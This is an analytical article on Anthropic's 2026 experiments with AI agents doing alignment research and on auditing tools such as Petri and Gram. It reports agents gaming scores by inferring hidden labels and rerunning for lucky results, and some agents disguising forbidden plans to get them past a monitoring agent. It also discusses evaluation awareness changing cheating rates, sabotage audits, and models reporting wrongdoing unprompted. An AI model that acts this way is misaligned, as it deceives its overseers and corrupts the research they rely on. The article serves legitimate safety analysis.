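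This differs only slightly from one of the methods the two human researchers had tuned, which used the confident labels and discarded the rest. The agents' version brings the rest back later and treats them with more caution. It is surprising that such a small change could almost triple the best human score. Some of the gain may come from the idea itself, and some from being able to try many versions of it against the scoring service.

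The researchers also wanted to know whether the agents were getting better scores just by adding more and more tricks, which would make their methods hard to reuse elsewhere. The methods became more complicated early on, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

The agents could check their scores without limit, so the 0.97 partly measures how well they had adapted to one test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The results on math and code are more informative because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks. The researchers tested two of the methods there, changing at most the settings.

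| Method | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The other method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The 0.47 was still double what people had achieved on code. The other method relied heavily on the student's own guesses before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for math.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which responses people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels using the strong model's own opinion. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the strong model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they asked for these preferences too crudely, by making the model choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning.

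The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* was not quite right to report that the winning method's effect vanished in production. Anthropic also calls the method tested there the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the best and give it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. So the trial doesn't tell us whether the method that scored 0.97 would help a Claude model. Its result does fit the pattern on code, where a method stopped working once the strong model no longer produced good judgments for it to use.

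Searching on small models may also lead agents to reject ideas that would work on larger ones. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in the experiment because the Qwen models weren't capable enough, and the researchers think these approaches might work on larger models. Agents could search on larger models instead, but each attempt would take more compute, and the experiment depended on attempts that took little.

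### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to get a high PGR without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer without using the teacher. On the coding data, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and whether that model's solutions tended to be correct. Other agents trained the same model many times with different random starting points, kept the version that scored best by chance and built on it.

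Some agents got the answers more directly. They inferred a few of the hidden labels from small changes in the score the service returned. On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked.

Running code is a good way to check it, but doing so counts as reward hacking here because the researchers wanted to learn about supervision, and they can't learn about that from a method that bypasses both the teacher and the student. The score doesn't capture this purpose, so someone who understood it had to look at what the agents had done.

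None of the authors had predicted these hacks, despite substantial effort to prevent them. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Testing a method on different or harder data from the same field is a common way to catch shortcuts, but it didn't work either, because the patterns held there too.

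Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Others may have gone unnoticed, but the best method's score of 0.94 on math makes it unlikely that the main result came from hacking alone. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on new datasets. Anthropic also wants people to inspect the results and the methods.

### The comparison with people

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list this experiment among those in which agents have beaten human experts, but they call the human comparison "bounded". They don't elaborate, but the comparison has some clear limits. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. The agents also had much more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents'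 total.

So 0.23 is a poor estimate of what people could achieve on this problem. A fairer test would give them 800 hours, permission to try anything and the same unlimited access to the scoring service.

The agents may still be useful to Anthropic even if they don't outperform the best people. They cost about $22 an hour, far less than a skilled researcher. If they can handle a well-specified problem, the person who would have worked on it can work on something else.

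### Does the bottleneck move to evaluation?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, by which they mean finding measures that agents can reliably improve without overfitting to them.

The researchers chose the problem and the measure. They picked two models with a large enough gap between them, and balanced the coding labels so that a model couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty of the question. They also suggested starting points, caught the agents' hacks and decided how to test the methods elsewhere. The agents did almost all the other work. Designing the evaluation was arguably the hardest part, since the researchers failed to predict the hacks.

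More effort on evaluation may not speed up most alignment research, although calling evaluation a bottleneck suggests that it could. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. OpenAI's team had already done much of the difficult work in 2023, when it found a version of the supervision problem with known answers. Many other alignment problems may have no such version.

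If people can't design enough evaluations, companies will be tempted to let agents design them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use Anthropic's experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people set the measure and agents optimize it. They expect agents to produce their own measures eventually. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect all the research that relied on it.

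Anthropic also suggests that agents might compensate for their lack of research taste by running many cheap experiments. They might stumble on the ideas that an excellent researcher would have thought of, or succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. In this experiment, the agents succeeded in many directions that the authors had expected to fail.

This works when an agent can try an idea in two hours and get a fairly reliable score for it. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had no such score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both papers. Both agents spent less than half of their credits and gave up their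 most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying something different.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Still, these agents ran on a newer model than Anthropic's agents had, and they ran fewer experiments than they could have. In April, the agents could use the score to decide which ideas to pursue and which to drop, so they hardly needed research taste.

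### From scored tasks to fuzzy ones

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution might help with tasks that have no score, such as judging whether a research project is well planned. People can label some plans as good or bad, but they will often be wrong. If a weak-to-strong method worked in every field, Anthropic could train Claude on those flawed labels and get a better judge than the people who wrote them. Automated researchers could then use that judge on tasks that have no score.

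Anthropic would have difficulty knowing whether it had worked, because calculating a PGR requires correct answers and fuzzy tasks don't come with any. Anthropic would have to assume that a method carries over from tasks with known answers. In the April experiment, one of the two methods failed to carry over from chat to code, and the researchers could see this only because they had the correct labels for the code. If the same happened with research plans, they might never find out. Bowkis and colleagues write more generally that people can't directly measure how well a skill generalizes to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task.

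The errors in the labels would also be different. On some fuzzy tasks people make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a plan because it sounds rigorous. A capable model could easily learn this preference, a danger that Burns and colleagues saw in models that know a lot about people. The errors of a tiny Qwen model aren't a good test of that danger.

Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than either Qwen model, so in effect a much stronger AI worked out how one weak model should teach another, using a scoring service that held the answers. People trying to supervise a superhuman model won't have an even more capable system to work out the method for them, or at least not one they already have reason to trust.

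This objection isn't fatal, because a good method is useful wherever it comes from. But agents would then have to find the method on models weaker than themselves, and it would have to keep working on much stronger ones. The trial on Sonnet 4 was a small step in that direction but produced no measurable gain. In Anthropic's August follow-up, Chen and colleagues turned to alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, and contrasted these with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight.

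### Methods that people may not be able to follow

Wen and colleagues report that people can still understand the agents' methods, and that checking a method takes far less time than inventing it. This somewhat supports the premise behind OpenAI's 2022 plan, that reviewing alignment research is much easier than doing it. The support is limited because they give no timings and the scoring service had already shown them which methods were worth reading.

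They do describe some of the ideas as "alien". Their example is a method called Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It uses the strong model's internal representation of each training example to check whether the teacher's label fits. For instance, a label is more likely to be correct if most similar examples have the same one. The student then trains only on the half of the examples whose labels fit best. People may not have thought of this combination, but they can see why it might help.

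The team expects that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and science will become a matter of raising scores without understanding why they rise. Anthropic adds that the ideas could be corrupted in ways people would struggle to catch. The company's 2023 proposal for process-oriented learning was meant to avoid this kind of problem, but the April experiment scored the agents only on outcomes.

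As a remedy, Wen and colleagues suggest legibility training, which would teach agents to produce work that people can follow. It could backfire if legibility is judged by people's approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards work for looking correct to people, the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. An agent could learn to give clear, convincing explanations of methods that don't work.

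They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might write a sound test for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goal) but save it in a file with "scheming" in the name. A tested model that can see the file name can tell what the test is for. A reviewer who noticed the name could fix it in seconds, but might well read only the test.

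## Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on correcting alignment failures

The April experiment dealt with supervising AI much smarter than people, which isn't really a problem yet. Anthropic's August follow-up dealt with faults that current models already show. For example, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to train a small model to lie less under pressure or to stop giving in to users who are wrong. In a second study, a weaker Claude model tried to correct a slightly stronger one.

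Chen and colleagues tried to automate this kind of work for three reasons. Public benchmarks exist for many of these faults, so agents' fixes can be scored. Progress is slow because a person has to propose each fix, run the experiment and check the result. The work is also safer to automate than open-ended research, where Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss the agents' errors. In the original report, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They later dropped the word "objective", a sensible change because people had chosen the benchmarks.

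### How the agents worked

The study covered ten failures. For each one, the researchers picked an openly available model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. Each round went like this:

1. The agent reads a survey of published methods, which four other agents have prepared, and looks at what has already been tried. It searches the web and picks a method.
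2. It writes a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it. The paper contains no results, and the agent can't change it later to fit the score.
3. A monitoring agent, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
4. The agent's program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns a score. The agent posts the result and the code to a shared forum and starts again.

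The winning method for deception targeted cases such as when a small model can correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital but goes along with a document that says it is Sydney. The agent's program asked the model plain questions and recorded its answers. It then asked again under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wanted to hear, and trained the model to keep to its original answer. If the prompt contained a falsehood, the model had to correct it. Training only on these examples might teach the model to contradict everything, so the agent added matching examples in which the statement was true and the model had to carry on normally.

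### The rules and the monitor

The rules banned training data that came from the agent itself or from any larger model. Otherwise, an agent could easily have improved a small model by writing thousands of good answers and training the model to copy them. This would only have passed on Claude's existing behavior, and it wouldn't help anyone align a model that had no better-behaved model to copy. The rules also banned training data from the benchmarks. Agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve on but never saw the test questions.

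The monitoring agent enforced these rules by reading the code of every method before training began. Another monitor compared the code with the research agent's short paper and rejected the method if the two didn't match or the paper left out something needed to repeat the work. The scoring program refused any model whose code hadn't passed. Research agents also had to submit a trained model. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents had submitted answers instead, which let them work out some of the hidden labels.

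The scoring program also checked whether training had damaged the small model's other abilities. It tested the model's college-level knowledge, grade-school math and instruction following, and disqualified a method if any of these scores was clearly lower than before training.

This check was fairly loose because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points to count as clearly lower. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all ten are unlikely to be. The winning fix for reward hacking, which had the best safety score in the study, also lowered the math score by 10 points.

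Anthropic's post nevertheless says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues are more careful in their revised report, saying that the methods "largely" preserve capability and that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

### The safety gap

The study's main measure is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

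share closed = (after − before) / (perfect − before)

Suppose a model resists pressure to lie in 60% of cases before training and 84% afterward. It has gained 24 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the method has closed 60% of the gap. A method that changes nothing scores 0, and one that makes the model worse scores below 0.

The formula resembles performance gap recovered, but closing the whole gap requires a perfect score, which a model with 2 billion parameters may be unable to reach. The share of the gap closed also doesn't measure how much bad behavior is left. A method that closes 60% of the gap would cut a model's rate of lying from 10% to 4%, or from 80% to 32%.

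Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so one weak result lowers the overall score sharply. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

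### Results on the ten failures

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
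| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

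The figure for deception comes from one run. Across several runs, Anthropic reports an average of 85%.

These scores come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on, so the tests they had never seen are more informative. For each failure, the researchers had withheld a benchmark that measured the same fault in a different setting. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then applied methods to larger models, retraining each one from scratch with the same recipe, and the improvement persisted. The larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. Anthropic's post gives the 4.7 figure, which comes from the test on power seeking. The ratio for deception was 4.5.

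The methods also did better than no training in almost all of the automated audits, which the researchers ran with Anthropic's tool Petri. But on deception, the winning method did no better in the audits than one from the middle of the leaderboard. The gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard may have come more from raising the score than from making the model safer. A model this small may also have had little room to become safer. The researchers checked only two failures in this way.

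Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When agents working on prompt injection tried to improve on just one, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third.

Chen and colleagues also had 12 agents spend a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, correcting ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. A model can look safer on all ten by refusing more requests, so the researchers disqualified any model that had become measurably more likely to refuse harmless ones. On the 32-billion model, the best attempt that passed this check closed 22% of the gap. The best attempt overall closed 48% but failed the check, as did most of the other rejected attempts. If nobody had thought of this check in advance, the agents would have delivered a model that scored more than twice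 as well but was less useful.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each participant had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Participants had up to eight hours per idea, and the researchers then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

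Anthropic illustrates this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure averages only the best method from each run, while the human figure averages every proposal. According to Anthropic's original report, the best human proposal that passed the capability check closed 51%, and another closed 68% but failed the check. Anthropic also says in the post that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which seems to compare the 82% with the disqualified 68%.

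A bigger problem is that people got only one attempt and never saw a score. The agents typically made about 150 attempts per failure and could see after each one which benchmark was lowering their score. That feedback matters a lot because a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets a total score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' best scores are also probably partly luck, since each is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

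The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, so their early attempts were mostly no better than the best that people managed in one try. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as to a plain question. Much of the agents' lead there probably came from refining that idea.

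Chen and colleagues accept most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. That reading is reasonable, and the costs support it. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Participants were paid $150 an hour, so a single human proposal could cost $1,200. These figures leave out GPU costs, but the agents would still be useful even if their results only matched people's.

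### Do the agents need human ideas?

The researchers also tried giving the agents a human idea to start from. The 30 runs that began this way had about the same results as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help with jailbreaks either. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first but returned to much the same ones within about 20 attempts.

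Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all 60 runs began with a survey of papers, most of them presumably written by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one trial without internet access, the researchers removed the survey and the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. The agents didn't need a person to tell them which known idea to try, but it is unclear whether they could manage without known ideas, as they might have to for new failures that nobody has written about.

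People seem to matter more when the task is less clearly defined. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied people directing research agents to create benchmarks and reports that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. In Chen and colleagues' division of labor, people choose or build the benchmarks.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the main study, a very capable model corrected much weaker ones. Alignment researchers will eventually face the reverse situation, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8. This version had some initial training on alignment-related examples, but not most of the alignment training Anthropic gives a model before release.

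Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. It could create training data but couldn't change the training method. The score came from Petri audits. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 made from simple templates and public datasets.

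Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, a figure that doesn't appear in the research report. The comparison is generous because Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for everything customers might do with it, while Sonnet 5 worked on ten failures and knew how the researchers would measure them. The 65% is also the best result from many attempts, measured on the same audit that Sonnet 5 used to choose among them.

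The large effect of so little data is still surprising, because in the main study, agents working on sycophancy in a small model closed at most 6% of the gap when they could change only the data, compared with 26% when they could also change the training method. Perhaps a large model can already behave well and needs only a few examples to do so more consistently, which would fit the idea behind weak-to-strong supervision.

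The study is a small test of bootstrapping. An existing model produced the alignment training for a more capable one, and this worked reasonably well by the available measure. But the test was much easier than the real task in several ways.

The two models were almost equally capable. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Bootstrapping would also involve small steps, but Opus 4.8 was not at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated May 28, says that the model did not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic also already knew how a well-trained Opus 4.8 performed, whereas with a real successor nobody would have a figure like the 72% to compare against.

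People also chose the ten failures to correct and the side effects that would disqualify an attempt. A more capable successor might have a fault that isn't on the list, and the experiment gave Sonnet 5 no reason to look for one. Bootstrapping is most likely to go wrong when a model shares faults with the model it is training, and the study doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 would detect such faults.

The researchers didn't test whether the improvement lasts, either. Companies put their models through a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as coding, and this could undo the alignment training. Finally, the study covered a single step. To learn whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next, someone would have to let the corrected Opus 4.8 align another model and repeat the process.

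### Anthropic's remark about Claude's successors

Anthropic introduces the Sonnet 5 study by looking ahead to a time when Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers. It says "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors".

Anthropic writes "when" rather than "if" in this sentence, so it seems to expect Claude to get that far. It is much less certain what the company would do then, because "might want" isn't a commitment. Anthropic doesn't say how it would decide that Claude had overtaken the best researchers, and the August comparison couldn't settle that. It also doesn't explain what "directly" means. Claude might prepare the training while people review it and decide whether to use the result, as they did in August, or people might stop checking, which would be handover.

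The remark is still significant because Anthropic made it as a company, while Leike had described something similar in January in a personal essay. In June, Anthropic wrote of AI that designs and develops its own successor without people, "We are not there yet", and added that such AI was not inevitable. By the end of August, the company was presenting an experiment as a way to assess whether Claude could take over the alignment part of that work.

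### Cheating and how Anthropic found it

The researchers used Claude to search the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. One model read each transcript in pieces and flagged anything suspicious, and Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged transcripts in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 transcripts, or 2.4% of all attempts. The count includes plans to cheat that failed or that the agent abandoned.

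In 26 cases, an agent tested the same model again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor by disguising it. For instance, an agent working on sycophancy noted that its plan did exactly what one of the benchmarks did, then wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Some agents did more than one of these things. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

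The eight disguised plans are more worrying than the 26 repeats. Careless human researchers also rerun experiments until they like the result, but an agent that plans how to mislead its reviewer shows, on a small scale, the behavior that would make an automated alignment researcher dangerous.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because the search relied heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models, and OpenAI already has this problem with its own. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

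The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final reviewer all ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots. Another reason for caution is that *Aligning Autoresearch* found current research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks. A simple way to estimate how much Claude missed would be to have people read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

### Since August

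Chen and colleagues have since narrowed their report's title. In August they wrote that automated researchers "can reliably mitigate alignment failures". The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark for the agents to improve on. The study also left out some familiar problems, such as political bias.

The agents could try so many ideas because each training run took half an hour. But some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Google DeepMind is more hopeful about this in its plan, at least for the near term.

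Anthropic released the code so others could use the system on their own models, but no independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) reuses the environment from the April experiment to study how one agent can influence another. Two agents with different research directions share a forum, and one can influence the other only through the findings it posts, including which results it reports and how it presents its own approach. The August agents used a similar forum and built on one another's code, so a misleading post by one of them could have affected the work of all five.

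## Whether alignment research can be measured well enough to automate

Anthropic's agents needed little help in April and August because each attempt earned a score. In the study where Sonnet 5 trained Opus 4.8, the score came from an automated audit. Agents can take over more alignment research this way only if such scores measure alignment. For research that has no score, companies need another reason to trust the result. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's researchers differ on how much to trust the scores and on what to do without them.

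### How Petri produces a score

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and released it to the public in October 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of what a researcher wants to find out. She might want to know what a model does when it finds signs of wrongdoing at the company that uses it. The audit then runs like this:

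1. An auditor model invents the company, writes the target model's instructions and makes up tools for it, such as a searchable folder of documents.
2. The target begins its task. Whenever it sends a message or uses a tool, the auditor makes up the response. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of behavior, such as deception and sycophancy.
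4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

This takes her a few minutes, because she doesn't have to build the scenario by hand. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds and found that some models would report their company's wrongdoing without being asked. Some tried to even when the company had only dumped clean water into the ocean or put sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following familiar story patterns. The researcher could only learn this by reading transcripts, because a model with strong convictions and a model acting out a story could both score high for whistleblowing.

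The scores also depend on which seeds people choose. Suppose a model blackmails people in half of blackmail scenarios and otherwise behaves perfectly. It misbehaves in 5% of the audit if 10 of 100 seeds involve blackmail, and in 10% if 20 do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. Comparisons may be enough for an automated researcher, which only has to identify which of two training methods produces the better model. But a comparison is fair only if both models approach the test in the same way.

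### Two views of what the score is worth

Leike considers audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He says in *Alignment is not solved* that they have been quite useful in guiding Anthropic's work and that their results fit with other tests, anecdotes and users' impressions.

Shah and Farquhar, of Google DeepMind's safety team, are less impressed. They write that a project in alignment evaluation is usually either important or tractable, but not both. They call automated auditing very tractable but are unsure whether it matters for existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. They think an evaluation that still worked on a model trying to deceive its testers would be hugely important but looks very intractable to build.

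Leike and the Google DeepMind team could both be right, because he compares audits with other available measures, while the team asks whether audits would catch the failure it fears most. The disagreement matters more once agents start optimizing audit scores. Leike thinks agents could work on the alignment of released models because it is one of the areas where he says researchers have made progress measurable. If Google DeepMind's doubts are justified, agents could improve the scores for months without making a catastrophe any less likely.

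The evidence so far suggests that audits work on models that don't hide what they are doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models. To study concealment, Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviors, such as a hidden loyalty, that they don't confess to when asked. Researchers know which behaviors were planted, so they can test which auditing tools work. It is harder to say whether the same tools would find a hidden behavior that a model had developed by itself.

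### Models that recognize the test

Leike's best guess in January 2026 was that models' awareness of being tested explained little of the improvement in their scores. The Petri update from the same month gives this some support. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. People also rewrote the seeds, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. These changes reduced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where the model stated that it was in a test. The rate of misaligned behavior stayed about the same for most models, although it should have risen if awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehavior. However, some models missed the less obvious opportunities, which could also have kept the rate down.

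Newer models make Leike's estimate harder to rely on. By June, Anthropic was describing Claude Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, it looked for awareness in the model's internal workings as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because the 43% figure could mean that the model was hiding something or only that it was slightly more polite.

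A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Models also rarely get such an obvious hint.

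Google DeepMind found that recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Gemini sometimes mistook an alignment test for a test of strategic ability and tried to do well on that instead. So researchers can't correct an audit by assuming that the model behaves somewhat worse in real use, because they may not know whether the audit made its behavior look better or worse.

This is a particular problem for automated research, because an agent that keeps whichever training method gets the best audit score may select for models that can tell they are being audited. The Sonnet 5 study rejected attempts that increased test awareness, but that safeguard depends on measuring test awareness well, which is getting harder.

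### What Gram changes

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's own version of Petri. Petri's standard scenarios range from flattery to whistleblowing. Gram tests only whether an AI agent doing coding or research will sabotage the work, so its results are easier to interpret.

Gram also lets researchers instruct the auditor just to simulate the setting and observe the target. A Petri auditor normally tries to bring out bad behavior, and may even write the beginning of the target's response, including misaligned reasoning. That can reveal what a model is capable of, but it's a poor guide to what the model would do without that prompting.

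Audits can exaggerate misalignment as well as miss it. In an audit across 17 scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of runs, and in up to 8% when the auditor nudged them. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges brought sabotage close to zero. If Gemini had been behaving well only because it recognized the tests, more realism should have increased sabotage. Much of the misbehavior seems to have come from playing along with a fictional scenario or pursuing a goal too eagerly.

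Another agent looks for the cause of any misbehavior, which is more useful to a developer than the score alone. It recreates the scenario and changes one thing at a time. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it. Gemini sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights.

These improvements also make automated research harder. Models misbehave less often in more realistic audits, so an agent learns less from each run. To reliably tell a model that sabotages 2% of tasks from one that sabotages 1%, an agent would need more than 2,000 runs of each.

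Google DeepMind also runs honeypot evaluations, which use real internal code and give a model an opportunity that only a misaligned model would take. For example, a model reviewing an upgrade to the system that monitors models like itself could find an excuse to undo the upgrade. No Gemini model took such an opportunity unless researchers had prompted it toward a hidden goal or made it more aware of its situation. Shah and Farquhar guess that these tests could catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones. Neither Gram nor the honeypots removes the team's doubt about existential safety, since a sufficiently capable model could presumably behave well in both.

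### Leike's ways around fuzzy tasks

Scores are still much better than nothing, and researchers have no scores for many fuzzy tasks. Leike admits that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. He doesn't really know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning can't help. For instance, if people have only labeled which of two research summaries they prefer, more reasoning may not help a model predict their choice.

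He counts automated alignment research itself as a hard fuzzy task. But he thinks companies may be able to automate a lot of it without solving fuzzy tasks in general, because so much of it is already measurable. Weak-to-strong supervision has performance gap recovered, for example, and researchers can measure control by having AI attack the safeguards. For the rest, he suggests four ways around the problem:

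- **Rubrics.** People write down what good work looks like, let agents optimize for it, and revise the criteria until they are hard to game.
- **Many attempts.** Agents try lots of ideas, including ones that a person with good taste would skip, and someone filters the findings.
- **Replication.** Agents repeat the most interesting results many times.
- **Training data for taste.** People make examples of good research judgment, and the model learns from them.

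The objection that copies of one model would make the same mistakes came from a reader replying to these proposals. The reader also argued that all research work requires judgment, even ordinary coding, so people can't isolate the parts that need it and check only those. If every copy tends to overlook the same kind of pattern in the data, nobody will see it in any of the plots.

How much this objection weakens the four proposals depends on where the final judgment comes from. Rubrics work when people can recognize a bad result after seeing it, as the researchers could with the reward hacks in April, which they hadn't predicted. People would not recognize a subtly wrong conclusion that they also found convincing.

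Trying many ideas could make the problem worse. Suppose one copy of a model generates 1,000 ideas and another picks the best. If the second copy tends to overrate elegant theories, it has 1,000 chances to find one that it overrates. The method therefore needs a filter whose weaknesses differ from those of the model generating the ideas. Using copies of the same model to replicate results has the same limit.

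Training the model on human examples of good research taste is the most direct answer, because it brings in judgment from outside the model. But all the copies would then inherit the biases of the people who made the examples, and those people might be poor guides once the research moved beyond what anyone knows.

Anthropic already gets some independence by mixing models from different companies. In the January update to Petri, it used two auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

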